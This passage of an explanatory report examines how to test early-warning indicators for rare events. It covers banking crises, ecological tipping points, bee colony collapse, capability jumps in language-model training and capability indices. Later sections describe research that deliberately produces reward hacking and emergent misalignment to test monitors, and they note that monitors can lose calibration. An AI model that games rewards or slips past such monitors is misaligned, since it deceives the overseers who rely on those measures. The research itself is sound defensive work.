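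An evaluator can reduce these problems by holding out one whole wave of crises at a time. The evaluator chooses the threshold without using any of the 2008 crises, tests it on all of them, and then repeats the process for the Asian crisis of the late 1990s and every other wave. This leaves a handful of tests instead of dozens, but it better measures whether the indicator will work in a future wave, which is what officials want to know.

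## Warning signs of ecological collapse and the bias of studying only collapses

Economists can calculate the false-alarm rate of a banking indicator because their records include calm years as well as crises. Ecologists have often tested warning signs only on lakes, fisheries and past climates already known to have changed abruptly. These tests give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and they can make a stable system look as if it was deteriorating.

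### How recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of stress at which the current state of a system stops being stable. A clear lake that receives slightly more nutrients every year may stay clear for decades and then quickly turn murky with algae. Far from the tipping point, the lake soon recovers from a storm or a hot week. Closer to it, the processes that restore the lake weaken and recovery takes longer, which ecologists call critical slowing down. The simplest equation for this is

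dX = r(θ − X) dt + σ dB

where X is the state of the system (such as the amount of algae), θ its normal level, r the rate at which it recovers, and σ the size of the random disturbances dB. Three results follow. A disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in a time of 1/r, the correlation between two readings taken a time t apart is e^(−rt), and the long-run variance is σ²/(2r). The table shows what happens as r falls, with monthly readings and σ fixed at 1.

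| Recovery rate r, per month | Recovery time | Correlation between successive months | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 0.90 | 5 |

As a lake recovers more slowly from disturbances, each reading resembles the previous one more closely (autocorrelation rises) and the effects of the disturbances accumulate (variance rises). Ecologists can calculate both statistics from ordinary monitoring data without a detailed model of the lake.

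Other causes can produce the same signs. Raising σ from 1 to about 3.2 while keeping r at 1 also gives a variance of 5, although the correlation stays at 0.37. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, warn that a more variable climate can raise variance in this way when no tipping point is near.

### Populations that collapsed by chance

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population with random births and deaths. The animals breed poorly at low density, so below a threshold deaths outnumber births and the population dies out. With the parameters they plot, the population fluctuates around 504 animals and the threshold is about 250. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never moved closer to a tipping point and critical slowing down could not occur.

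Even so, 266 simulated populations strayed below the threshold by chance and collapsed. The paper gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the share that collapsed is unclear. For each of the 266, the researchers took a stretch of data that ended just before the collapse and calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window half the length of that stretch. They measured the trend in each with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of readings in which the later one is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means that every reading is higher than the one before, and 0 means no trend.

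Both indicators rose more often in the collapsed populations than in a random sample of the simulations, and many of the τ values were well above those of otherwise identical populations that survived. This happened because a population can fall from about 500 to below 250, against a strong pull back towards 500, only through a rapid run of bad luck. During that run, each reading is close to the previous one and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. A second model, with different equations, gave the same result.

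Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were not right just because these populations did collapse. Collapse was still unlikely at the time of the warning, because the pull back toward equilibrium was strong. A sign that is more common before collapses does carry information about them, but here the information comes from the final fall itself, so it gives little lead time. It is also not evidence that conditions had been deteriorating, which is what the indicator is supposed to detect.

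Leaving out the final fall would remove the bias, but ecologists would need to know the normal level to see where the fall begins. That level moves when a system really is approaching a tipping point.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The paper's title refers to a mistake in criminal trials. In *People v. Collins*, a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The lower court had treated the probability of the evidence if the defendant was innocent as the probability that he was innocent given the evidence. The two differ because, in a population of millions, several innocent people might match.

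Studies of past collapses invite the same confusion. They estimate the probability of a signal given a collapse, while a lake manager needs the probability of a collapse given a signal. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(collapse | signal) = P(signal | collapse) × P(collapse) / P(signal)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lakes will collapse in the next decade and that the signal appears in 16 of those 20. A study of only the collapsed lakes would report a hit rate of 80%. To judge how likely a lake with the signal is to collapse, a manager also needs to know how often the signal appears in the other 980 lakes.

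| Surviving lakes that show the signal | False alarms | Chance of collapse after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 25% |
| 30% | 294 | 5% |
| 80% | 784 | 2% |

In the last row the signal is worthless, because 2% is also the base rate. A study of only the 20 collapses cannot distinguish the three cases.

### False alarms under favourable conditions

In the same year, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated how many false alarms one must accept to catch most collapses. They used three series of data: a simulated population under growing stress, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice-core record from before a glaciation. For each series, they did the following:

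1. They fitted two models to the data, the stable one given by the equation above and one in which recovery steadily weakens as a tipping point approaches.
2. They simulated 500 new series from each model.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that it caught 90% of the deteriorating series, and counted how many of the stable series also crossed it.

They tested three indicators: the trend in variance, the trend in autocorrelation, and a direct comparison of how well the two models fit each series. The table gives their figures for the variance trend and the model comparison.

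| Data | Readings | False-alarm rate, variance | False-alarm rate, model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that sounded at random in 90% of all series would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 90%, so the variance did no better than chance for the ice core. With false alarms limited to 5%, the variance detected 25% of the deteriorating simulated populations and about 5% of the deteriorating series in the other two cases. The model comparison detected 61% of the deteriorating simulated populations, and 34% and 100% of the deteriorating series in the other two cases.

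These conditions favour the indicators, because every simulated collapse came from the process they are designed to detect. Even the best result for the variance would be little use for predicting a rare event. With a base rate of 2%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 49%, a collapse would follow only 3.6% of alarms. The perfect score for the model comparison suggests that a long record can help a lot, but only if the real climate behaves like the fitted models.

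Real lakes gave similar results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition (an abrupt change of the kind the theory describes) and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions but gave false alarms on 80% of the other series. Its Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.12, barely above the zero that a constant alarm would get. A version trained on rescaled data detected 12% of the transitions and had a false-alarm rate of 23%, which is worse than chance. O'Brien and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave the most correct predictions for the transitioning lakes, so the hit rates are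 probably too high.

### Ten honey bee colonies

Bees keep their hive at about 35 °C in summer, and earlier research had proposed using hive temperature to warn of colony collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They used sensor readings taken every 20 minutes in ten colonies in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Beekeepers had treated five of the colonies against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite, and left the other five infested. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated ones survived.

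The researchers first checked whether theory predicts a signal. In three mathematical models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foragers leads to a tipping point with critical slowing down. But in simulations, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data. A single year of data produced no lasting signal, however often the simulated colony was measured. Mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within one or two years, so the warning would often come too late.

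In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose as the theory predicts, particularly in the infested colonies. But they often rose in the surviving colonies too, so someone who studied only the collapsed colonies could have wrongly concluded that the indicators worked. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the measure used for banking indicators, where 0.5 means that an indicator separates collapsed colonies from survivors no better than chance.

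| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Mean temperature did best, but it would have made a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues list the dates when its trend first stayed above the best threshold for at least five days. With daily data, this happened in two of the four colonies that collapsed and all six that survived. With 20-minute data, it happened in all ten colonies.

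Ten colonies are a very small sample. If each colony counted as one independent reading, the area under the curve for a worthless indicator would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so every figure in the table is compatible with no skill. The data make a very accurate signal unlikely but cannot rule out a modest one. The near overlap between infestation and collapse should have helped the indicators, since one that detected only the mites would still have separated the groups well.

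A better explanation for the failure is that temperature is a poor measure of a colony's strength. In some hives, the temperature stayed steady while the number of bees fell. The random fluctuations in temperature also differed from those the standard theory assumes. Critical slowing down may therefore occur in bee colonies without producing a usable warning in their temperature records.

### Where the signals have worked

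Supporters of these signals can reply that critics often test them on events the theory was never meant to predict. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that critical slowing down should precede a collapse when slowly growing stress wears away a system's stability, but not when the cause is a chance fluctuation, a sudden shock such as a marine heatwave, or stress that grows too fast for the system to adjust.

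This is a fair point about the theory, but it only partly answers the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the lake records by type of change and still found that most indicators performed poorly. The signals can also fail when there is a tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found model ecosystems that collapse without the usual signals, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall beforehand. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo such a transition. As with the nowcasts, supporters therefore need to state in advance the mechanism and the direction in which they expect the indicators to move.

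Experiments provide better support because researchers who push a system towards a tipping point know why it changes, and can check for false alarms in a similar system they leave alone. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and saw warning signals of a shift in its food web, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found spatial warning signals in a lake before an algal bloom they had induced by adding nutrients, and none in a lake without added nutrients.

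*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports six whole-lake nutrient additions, five of which led to blooms. At least one indicator gave warning of the peak in all but one case. But requiring only one indicator is a lenient standard, because each extra indicator adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether people could act on a warning. Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake in Michigan and stopped when the readings crossed limits they had set beforehand. The algae soon declined. A second lake, which kept receiving nutrients, developed a large bloom more than two weeks after the warning. This suggests that the alarm was not false. Central banks have no such comparison when they raise capital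 requirements and no crisis follows.

These experiments show that the mechanism exists in real lakes and can give useful warnings. They provide much less evidence about how often false alarms occur, because they include so few undisturbed lakes. If one undisturbed lake shows no signal, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 95%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If six independent undisturbed lakes show no signal, it could still be as high as 39%.

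### Histories in which nothing happened

Evaluators must therefore also test an indicator on comparable histories in which no shock occurred. They should choose these histories before looking at the indicator, then use the same data preparation, record length and alarm threshold as for the collapses.

The cases of collapse and survival should also involve similar stress. If all the surviving lakes are pristine, an indicator can score well by detecting pollution, even if it doesn't predict which polluted lakes will collapse. The most informative case in the bee study was the infested colony that survived, but there was only one. For the same reason, a banking indicator should be tested on credit booms that ended without a crisis as well as on years with little lending.

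The number of histories needed depends on how low the false-alarm rate must be. Ten independent histories without an alarm show only that the rate is probably below 26%, and showing that it is probably below 5% takes 59. If the hit rate is 90% and the base rate is 2%, about 7% of alarms would be followed by a shock at a false-alarm rate of 26%, compared with about 27% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

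Because shocks are rare, evaluators can usually find calm periods more easily than collapses. Calm periods in which the danger looked real are harder to find, but researchers can sometimes produce them on purpose, as they have done when training AI models.

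## Abilities that appear suddenly in training, produced on purpose to test a warning

Researchers can sometimes produce rare events on purpose instead of waiting for them. Some abilities of language models appear within a short stretch of training, so each is a small capability jump, and a small model takes little enough computing power to train dozens of times. Researchers can also train models in similar runs where the ability cannot appear, which lets them measure the false-alarm rate that is missing from records of past collapses. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, produced both kinds of run to test an alarm for one ability. Howe is an independent author who worked alone with one consumer graphics card, so the results need replication. Howe also reports the tests that the alarms failed, which are at least as useful as the successes to anyone designing an alarm.

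### How a model learns to copy

The ability is induction, which means copying a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Agnes Dalby" and later repeats "Agnes", a model capable of induction predicts "Dalby" next, even if the full name never occurred in its training data.

In transformers, the standard architecture for language models, two attention heads do this together. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from earlier in the text to the current position. A previous-token head gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a record of the token before it. An induction head, in a later layer, then finds the token whose record is "Agnes", which is "Dalby", and copies it. The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first and could serve as a warning.

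An experiment by Olsson and colleagues (2022), described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports this order. Olsson's team built the previous-token head's contribution into the architecture. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual.

Induction also appears abruptly. Howe examined Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models predicted a random sequence hardly better the second time it appeared than the first. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, they gave the correct token, on average, more than 10,000 times as high a probability the second time as the first. The previous-token head had already formed by the earlier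 checkpoint.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their random seed

Public checkpoints were too far apart to time the change precisely, so Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language and measured them often:

- Thirty runs had identical settings and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights. All 30 learned induction.
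- Ten runs used the same language without repeated passages, so the models gained nothing by learning to copy.
- Five runs used models with one layer, too few for an induction head to build on a previous-token head.

The event was the first time a model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two measurements in a row. An advantage of 2 nats is a roughly sevenfold increase in the probability of the correct token. Howe had first defined the event as reaching half of each run's maximum, but one extreme value late in a run was enough to shift the event's date. The alarm sounded when the previous-token score, which measures how strongly an early head attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

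The 30 models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one update of the weights. In all 30, the alarm came before the model learned induction, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and the timing of the event was 0.977. This measure is 1 if the alarms come in the same order as the events and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. None of the 15 blocked runs raised an alarm.

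The baseline forecast for these runs is a formula that needs no alarm at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads appear after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates, where B is the number of passages the model reads per update and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B brings the event forward by about 23%, and doubling C by about 35%. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986. The formula also gives its answer before training starts, so it has a longer lead time than any alarm.

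But the formula predicts the same event time for all 30 of Howe's runs, so the alarm helps only with the remaining variation between seeds, which is small. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set beforehand. The alarm still narrows the window in which to expect the event. Someone who knew only the range of past event times would have to allow for 1,750 steps. Howe used 15 runs to set an interval 300 steps wide around the alarm's forecast, and it contained the event in all of the other 15.

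### Correlation without lead time

Howe compared the alarm with a rule that sounded when training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, fell below a threshold. Howe used the best threshold that a search could find. The rule's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it sounded 25 steps after the event.

Comparing the two rules by correlation alone, as Howe had planned, would have made them look equally good, because rank correlation doesn't measure lead time. An alarm that always sounds 1,000 steps too late has a perfect rank correlation, just like one that sounds exactly when the event happens. An alarm with high correlation but no lead time only detects an event in progress, so an evaluator should report correlation and lead time together.

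An independent project found the same gap in a monitor for harmful behaviour. Models fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad advice can start to give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that measures a model's internal activity at each checkpoint. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.989, so it separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones almost perfectly. Yet in 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a way to decide, with little compute, when to run fuller tests, and do not present it as a reliable advance warning.

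A long lead is also of little use if the warning's timing doesn't correlate with when the ability appears. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. This number collapsed and partly recovered before the models learned any of the hard tasks. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it did so about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve logical deduction problems. But the collapse came within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, so an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 every time would have given about the same lead.

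Billa's measure also failed to predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first. The models learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, so there were almost no cases where an ability failed to appear on which to check the measure. The best check is a smaller Pythia model, which went through the same collapse and recovery but never solved more than 28% of the deduction problems and later fell to 4%. For that model, the signal was arguably a false alarm.

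### Blind tests on new settings

Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all early-warning evidence from AI training is retrospective. Researchers find a signal in a finished run and trace it back through the saved checkpoints. This makes it easy to choose a signal or threshold that happens to fit that run.

A blind, pre-registered test prevents this because the researcher publishes the whole rule before the test data exist. Howe set the alarm threshold in advance, along with the forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, then trained new models under changed settings and scored the forecasts once.

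| What changed | Events inside the interval | Rank correlation | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repetitions in the text | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

The forecast intervals were meant to contain 90% of events, and they contained 19 of 20. With so few runs, the 95% confidence range for their true coverage is 75% to nearly 100%, so the forecasts were good but their exact reliability is uncertain. Howe published time-stamped records of the rules, which makes it harder to change them unnoticed, but no third party held those records, and the same person designed, ran and scored the tests.

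A pre-registered rule can pass a blind test on new data and still fail elsewhere if the test left unchanged the one thing on which the rule depends. When Howe later halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the delay between alarm and event grew 2.27-fold. Halving the number of passages per update lengthened it 2.35-fold. A rule predicting a fixed delay of about 975 steps would have failed in both cases. It had passed the blind tests because neither of the changes made in those tests had much effect on how fast the models learned.

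Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio. In 80 runs across all the settings, the alarm typically sounded 84% of the way to the event, so the event should come at about 1.19 times the alarm's step. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step contained all five events.

If the alarm sounds at step 5,500, this interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480. That is more than four times as wide as the first interval, which was 300 steps wide, and almost as wide as the spread of event times in the first 30 runs. The five ratios in the third test were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval might work, but five runs are too few to justify one.

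### A language built as a trap

The first 15 blocked runs produced no false alarms, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed. Like pristine lakes in a test of ecological warnings, the runs without repeated passages never came close to triggering an alarm. Their previous-token scores never rose above 0.061, and the threshold was 0.10. Howe had expected a previous-token head to form in these runs anyway, but the next token in their language depended only on the current one, so such a head would not have helped the model predict it.

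Howe therefore built a language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one. This made previous-token heads useful even in models that could not learn induction. The simple alarm sounded in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Someone who had studied only models that learned induction would have trusted this alarm, committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

The repaired rule required a second signal, a slight early improvement in copying, at the same measurement as the previous-token score. The second signal was also unreliable alone, raising brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. In the first language, Howe had found almost no correlation (−0.03) between an early improvement in copying and the timing of the event. But the combined rule raised no false alarms in the trap language's 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where induction appeared, the alarms came in the same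 order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Howe had fixed the combined rule before these runs, but after two earlier attempts at a trap language had failed. In one, the models could not learn the extra pattern, so previous-token heads had no use. In the other, the models had so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended. Building a convincing non-event can take several attempts, and reporting the failed ones lets readers judge how carefully the final one was chosen.

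The combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but that is too few runs for Howe to call the false-alarm rate "certified". If the runs are independent, the true rate could still be about 9%, high enough that most alarms for a rare event would be false.

Manufactured runs also don't measure precision in real use, because their base rate is arbitrary. Howe chose to train 30 models that could learn induction and 15 that could not, so two thirds of the first runs contained an event. The hit rate and false-alarm rate may carry over, but only if the manufactured runs resemble the real ones.

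### Quiet alarms that fail when the recipe changes

Before turning to language models, Howe studied another sudden change, known as grokking, in 466 training runs. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new examples correctly. Howe could vary the amount of training before this change by a factor of up to 100 by altering the training recipe.

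On familiar runs, the alarm that best controlled false alarms combined several signals. It gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising, with no false alarms on the blocked runs. When Howe changed the training recipe, the lead fell to zero. The alarm had avoided false alarms partly by filtering out promising signals when the overall size of the model's weights was outside the usual range. Models with weights of that size never generalised in ordinary runs, but they did under the new recipe, so the filter suppressed correct alarms.

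A simpler alarm used only the contents of the model's internal representations. It still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning after the change, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that looked promising and never developed the ability. There is thus a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and staying robust to change, because each condition added to prevent false alarms on familiar data may stop holding.

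Knowing the mechanism eased the trade-off. Howe combined the simple reading with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that generalisation was possible, rather than a range fitted to the runs at hand. After the change, this alarm still had a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events. In one set of grokking runs, however, some models had learned all the relevant structure but still could not generalise, and their runs gave stronger signals of progress than successful runs did before their events. None of the alarms Howe tried could keep the false-alarm rate in that set at or below 5%.

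The longest apparent lead in the first tests, 34,200 steps, came from a probe that needed no knowledge of the correct answers. In Howe's pre-registered confirmation test, however, the probe raised false alarms on new blocked runs. A closer look showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training recipe, which happened to correlate with how early generalisation occurred. When an event is produced on purpose, an indicator may detect the intervention used to produce it instead of the approach of the event. The best protection is to apply the same intervention to some runs in which the event cannot occur.

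Other attempts to forecast grokking had similar difficulties. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a warning before the change in 14 of 15 models that grokked on one task and 11 of 12 on another. Only one run on each task did not grok, so these results provide almost no evidence about false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports hits, false alarms and lead time together, for five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. Its alarm goes off when a measure of irregularity in training exceeds a multiple of its normal level.

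| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal, once | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times normal, twice in a row | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times normal, once | 40% | 25% | Not reported |

The measure's area under the ROC curve was about 0.93, but the threshold Wang and colleagues fixed in advance gave false alarms in half of the runs that did not grok. On another group of seeds, the same threshold produced hardly any alarms and caught none of the events. The researchers conclude that the alarm is not ready for use, because it is sensitive to the choice of seeds and the second group does not validate the threshold.

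Changing the model can harm a monitor's accuracy as much as changing the training recipe. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their misalignment monitor to a larger model without adjusting it, one version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it with data from that model, it missed 16%. An institution that relies on such a monitor should therefore retest it after every substantial change in training. Lost calibration is hard to notice because a monitor that misses danger gives the same silence as one that correctly finds none.

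### Frontier models, which developers train once

Howe does not claim that the alarm would work on the most capable (frontier) models. The first obstacle is that researchers rarely know which internal component comes before an ability that worries them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws as "a step-change over previous frontier models". Outsiders do not know what caused it. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes it to direct training on cyberattacks rather than to a research breakthrough or larger-scale training on text. An alarm like Howe's requires much more detailed knowledge than that.

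Even for induction, the best-understood case, knowing the mechanism does not give one formula for the timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified task and architecture, and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. In the natural text that Aoyama and colleagues used, longer contexts made induction appear after fewer updates. These two settings differ a great deal, but small test models also differ a great deal from a frontier system, so a timing formula that fits the test models may not fit the frontier system.

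The second obstacle is that a frontier run happens only once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that succeeded and models that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump or none, depending on the seeds. A forecast for a single large run should be a probability, and one outcome is not enough to check whether that probability was right.

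Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation during training. They examined ten Pythia models at each of five sizes. The same ability appeared at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Those failures are natural non-events, which are more realistic than runs that a researcher has deliberately blocked. But the abilities appeared between the same two checkpoints as the attention patterns behind them, so the study leaves open how much warning the patterns would give. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, the ability appeared there too, which supports the view that the ability is delayed until the patterns form.

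van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, published these extra runs, and found that training was largely consistent from seed to seed, with two outliers among the 50 runs. Howe wrote that public models offer only one run per configuration, which overlooks this collection. The real difficulty is the spacing of the checkpoints. They jump from step 512 to step 1,000, or from 1.07 to 2.1 billion tokens, and induction appears in between. Repeating a few of these runs with more frequent checkpoints would be a relatively cheap way for someone else to test Howe's alarm on natural language.

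Training runs in which an ability is deliberately blocked may be feasible at larger scales. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters that did not acquire knowledge of biological hazards targeted by their developers, who had removed related information from the training data. Such models could serve as blocked runs in a test of an alarm for that knowledge. The survey also describes work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a task to predict whether larger models, trained with up to four times as much computing power, would acquire the ability. This method does not require knowledge of the internal mechanism, but a new generation of frontier models may involve a more than fourfold increase in computing power.

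Researchers have also begun to produce harmful behaviour on purpose. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces six forms of it. The researchers dated the start of each form using 12 pairs of thresholds set beforehand, and five of them checked the dates in a blinded audit. Developers can test their detectors against these dates.

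In another experiment, reported in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), an internal signal crossed its threshold about 40 steps before sustained reward hacking began. The researchers call that threshold descriptive, so this lead still needs a blind test. The lead may also depend on the training setup. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same initial model can start to hack at very different times when researchers change the learning rate or the order of the tasks. It also shows that a model that hacks more often at first does not necessarily reach frequent hacking sooner.

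A developer could already use these methods on small versions of its own models. It could train several seeds, block the ability in some of them, include cases that look dangerous but where no jump occurs, and freeze the alarm before the main run. A false alarm would do little harm if the response was an extra round of testing, but might do a great deal if the response was to stop the run. These methods require frequent checkpoints and access to a model's internal activity. Outsiders seldom have either for frontier models, so they have to look for a jump in the test scores of models already released.

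## Public capability indices and the detection of a jump

A single benchmark is a poor guide to sudden progress because, when a test is too hard or too easy for the models, their scores stay near 0% or 100% even as their capability changes. A capability index combines benchmarks of many difficulties so that some are still informative about the newest models.

### From benchmark scores to an index

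Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 17%, o1 (2.28) 75% and GPT-5 (2.65) 93%. The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI rescales them for the ECI so that Claude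 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The curve relating capability to benchmark score flattens at both ends, so a small gain in capability raises a score near 50% about five times as much as a score near 95%. The index therefore needs benchmarks that the best models still often fail. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimated pace of progress. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54.

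METR's time horizon measures progress in human working time, a more familiar unit. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long human experts take to complete each task in a set. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with each extra 0.19 units doubling the horizon, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to a steady doubling time.

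Time horizons measure the pace of progress more reliably than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

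### A jump and a change of pace

Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on the ECI. A one-off jump of 6 points would put them about five months ahead of the earlier trend, and they would stay that far ahead. If the pace doubled instead, they would also be about 6 points ahead after five months, but 14 points ahead after a year and 28 after two. The two changes look alike at first but call for different responses. After a jump, a company or government has to bring its safeguards forward once, while a faster pace also shortens every later deadline.

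The break of 2024 raised both the level of the best scores and the pace of progress. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The reasoning trend line also starts higher. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace.

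Ho and colleagues fitted two slopes with a single breakpoint to the same period and dated the change to April 2024, five months before those models appeared. This is probably because a line that cannot jump has to bend early to reach the later scores. An evaluator who allows only one kind of break may therefore misdate the change.

Both ideas assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. Benchmark data may show only which of two models is better, and Lewis thinks such data cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. Time horizons are one example. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes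 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress would look like a burst as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

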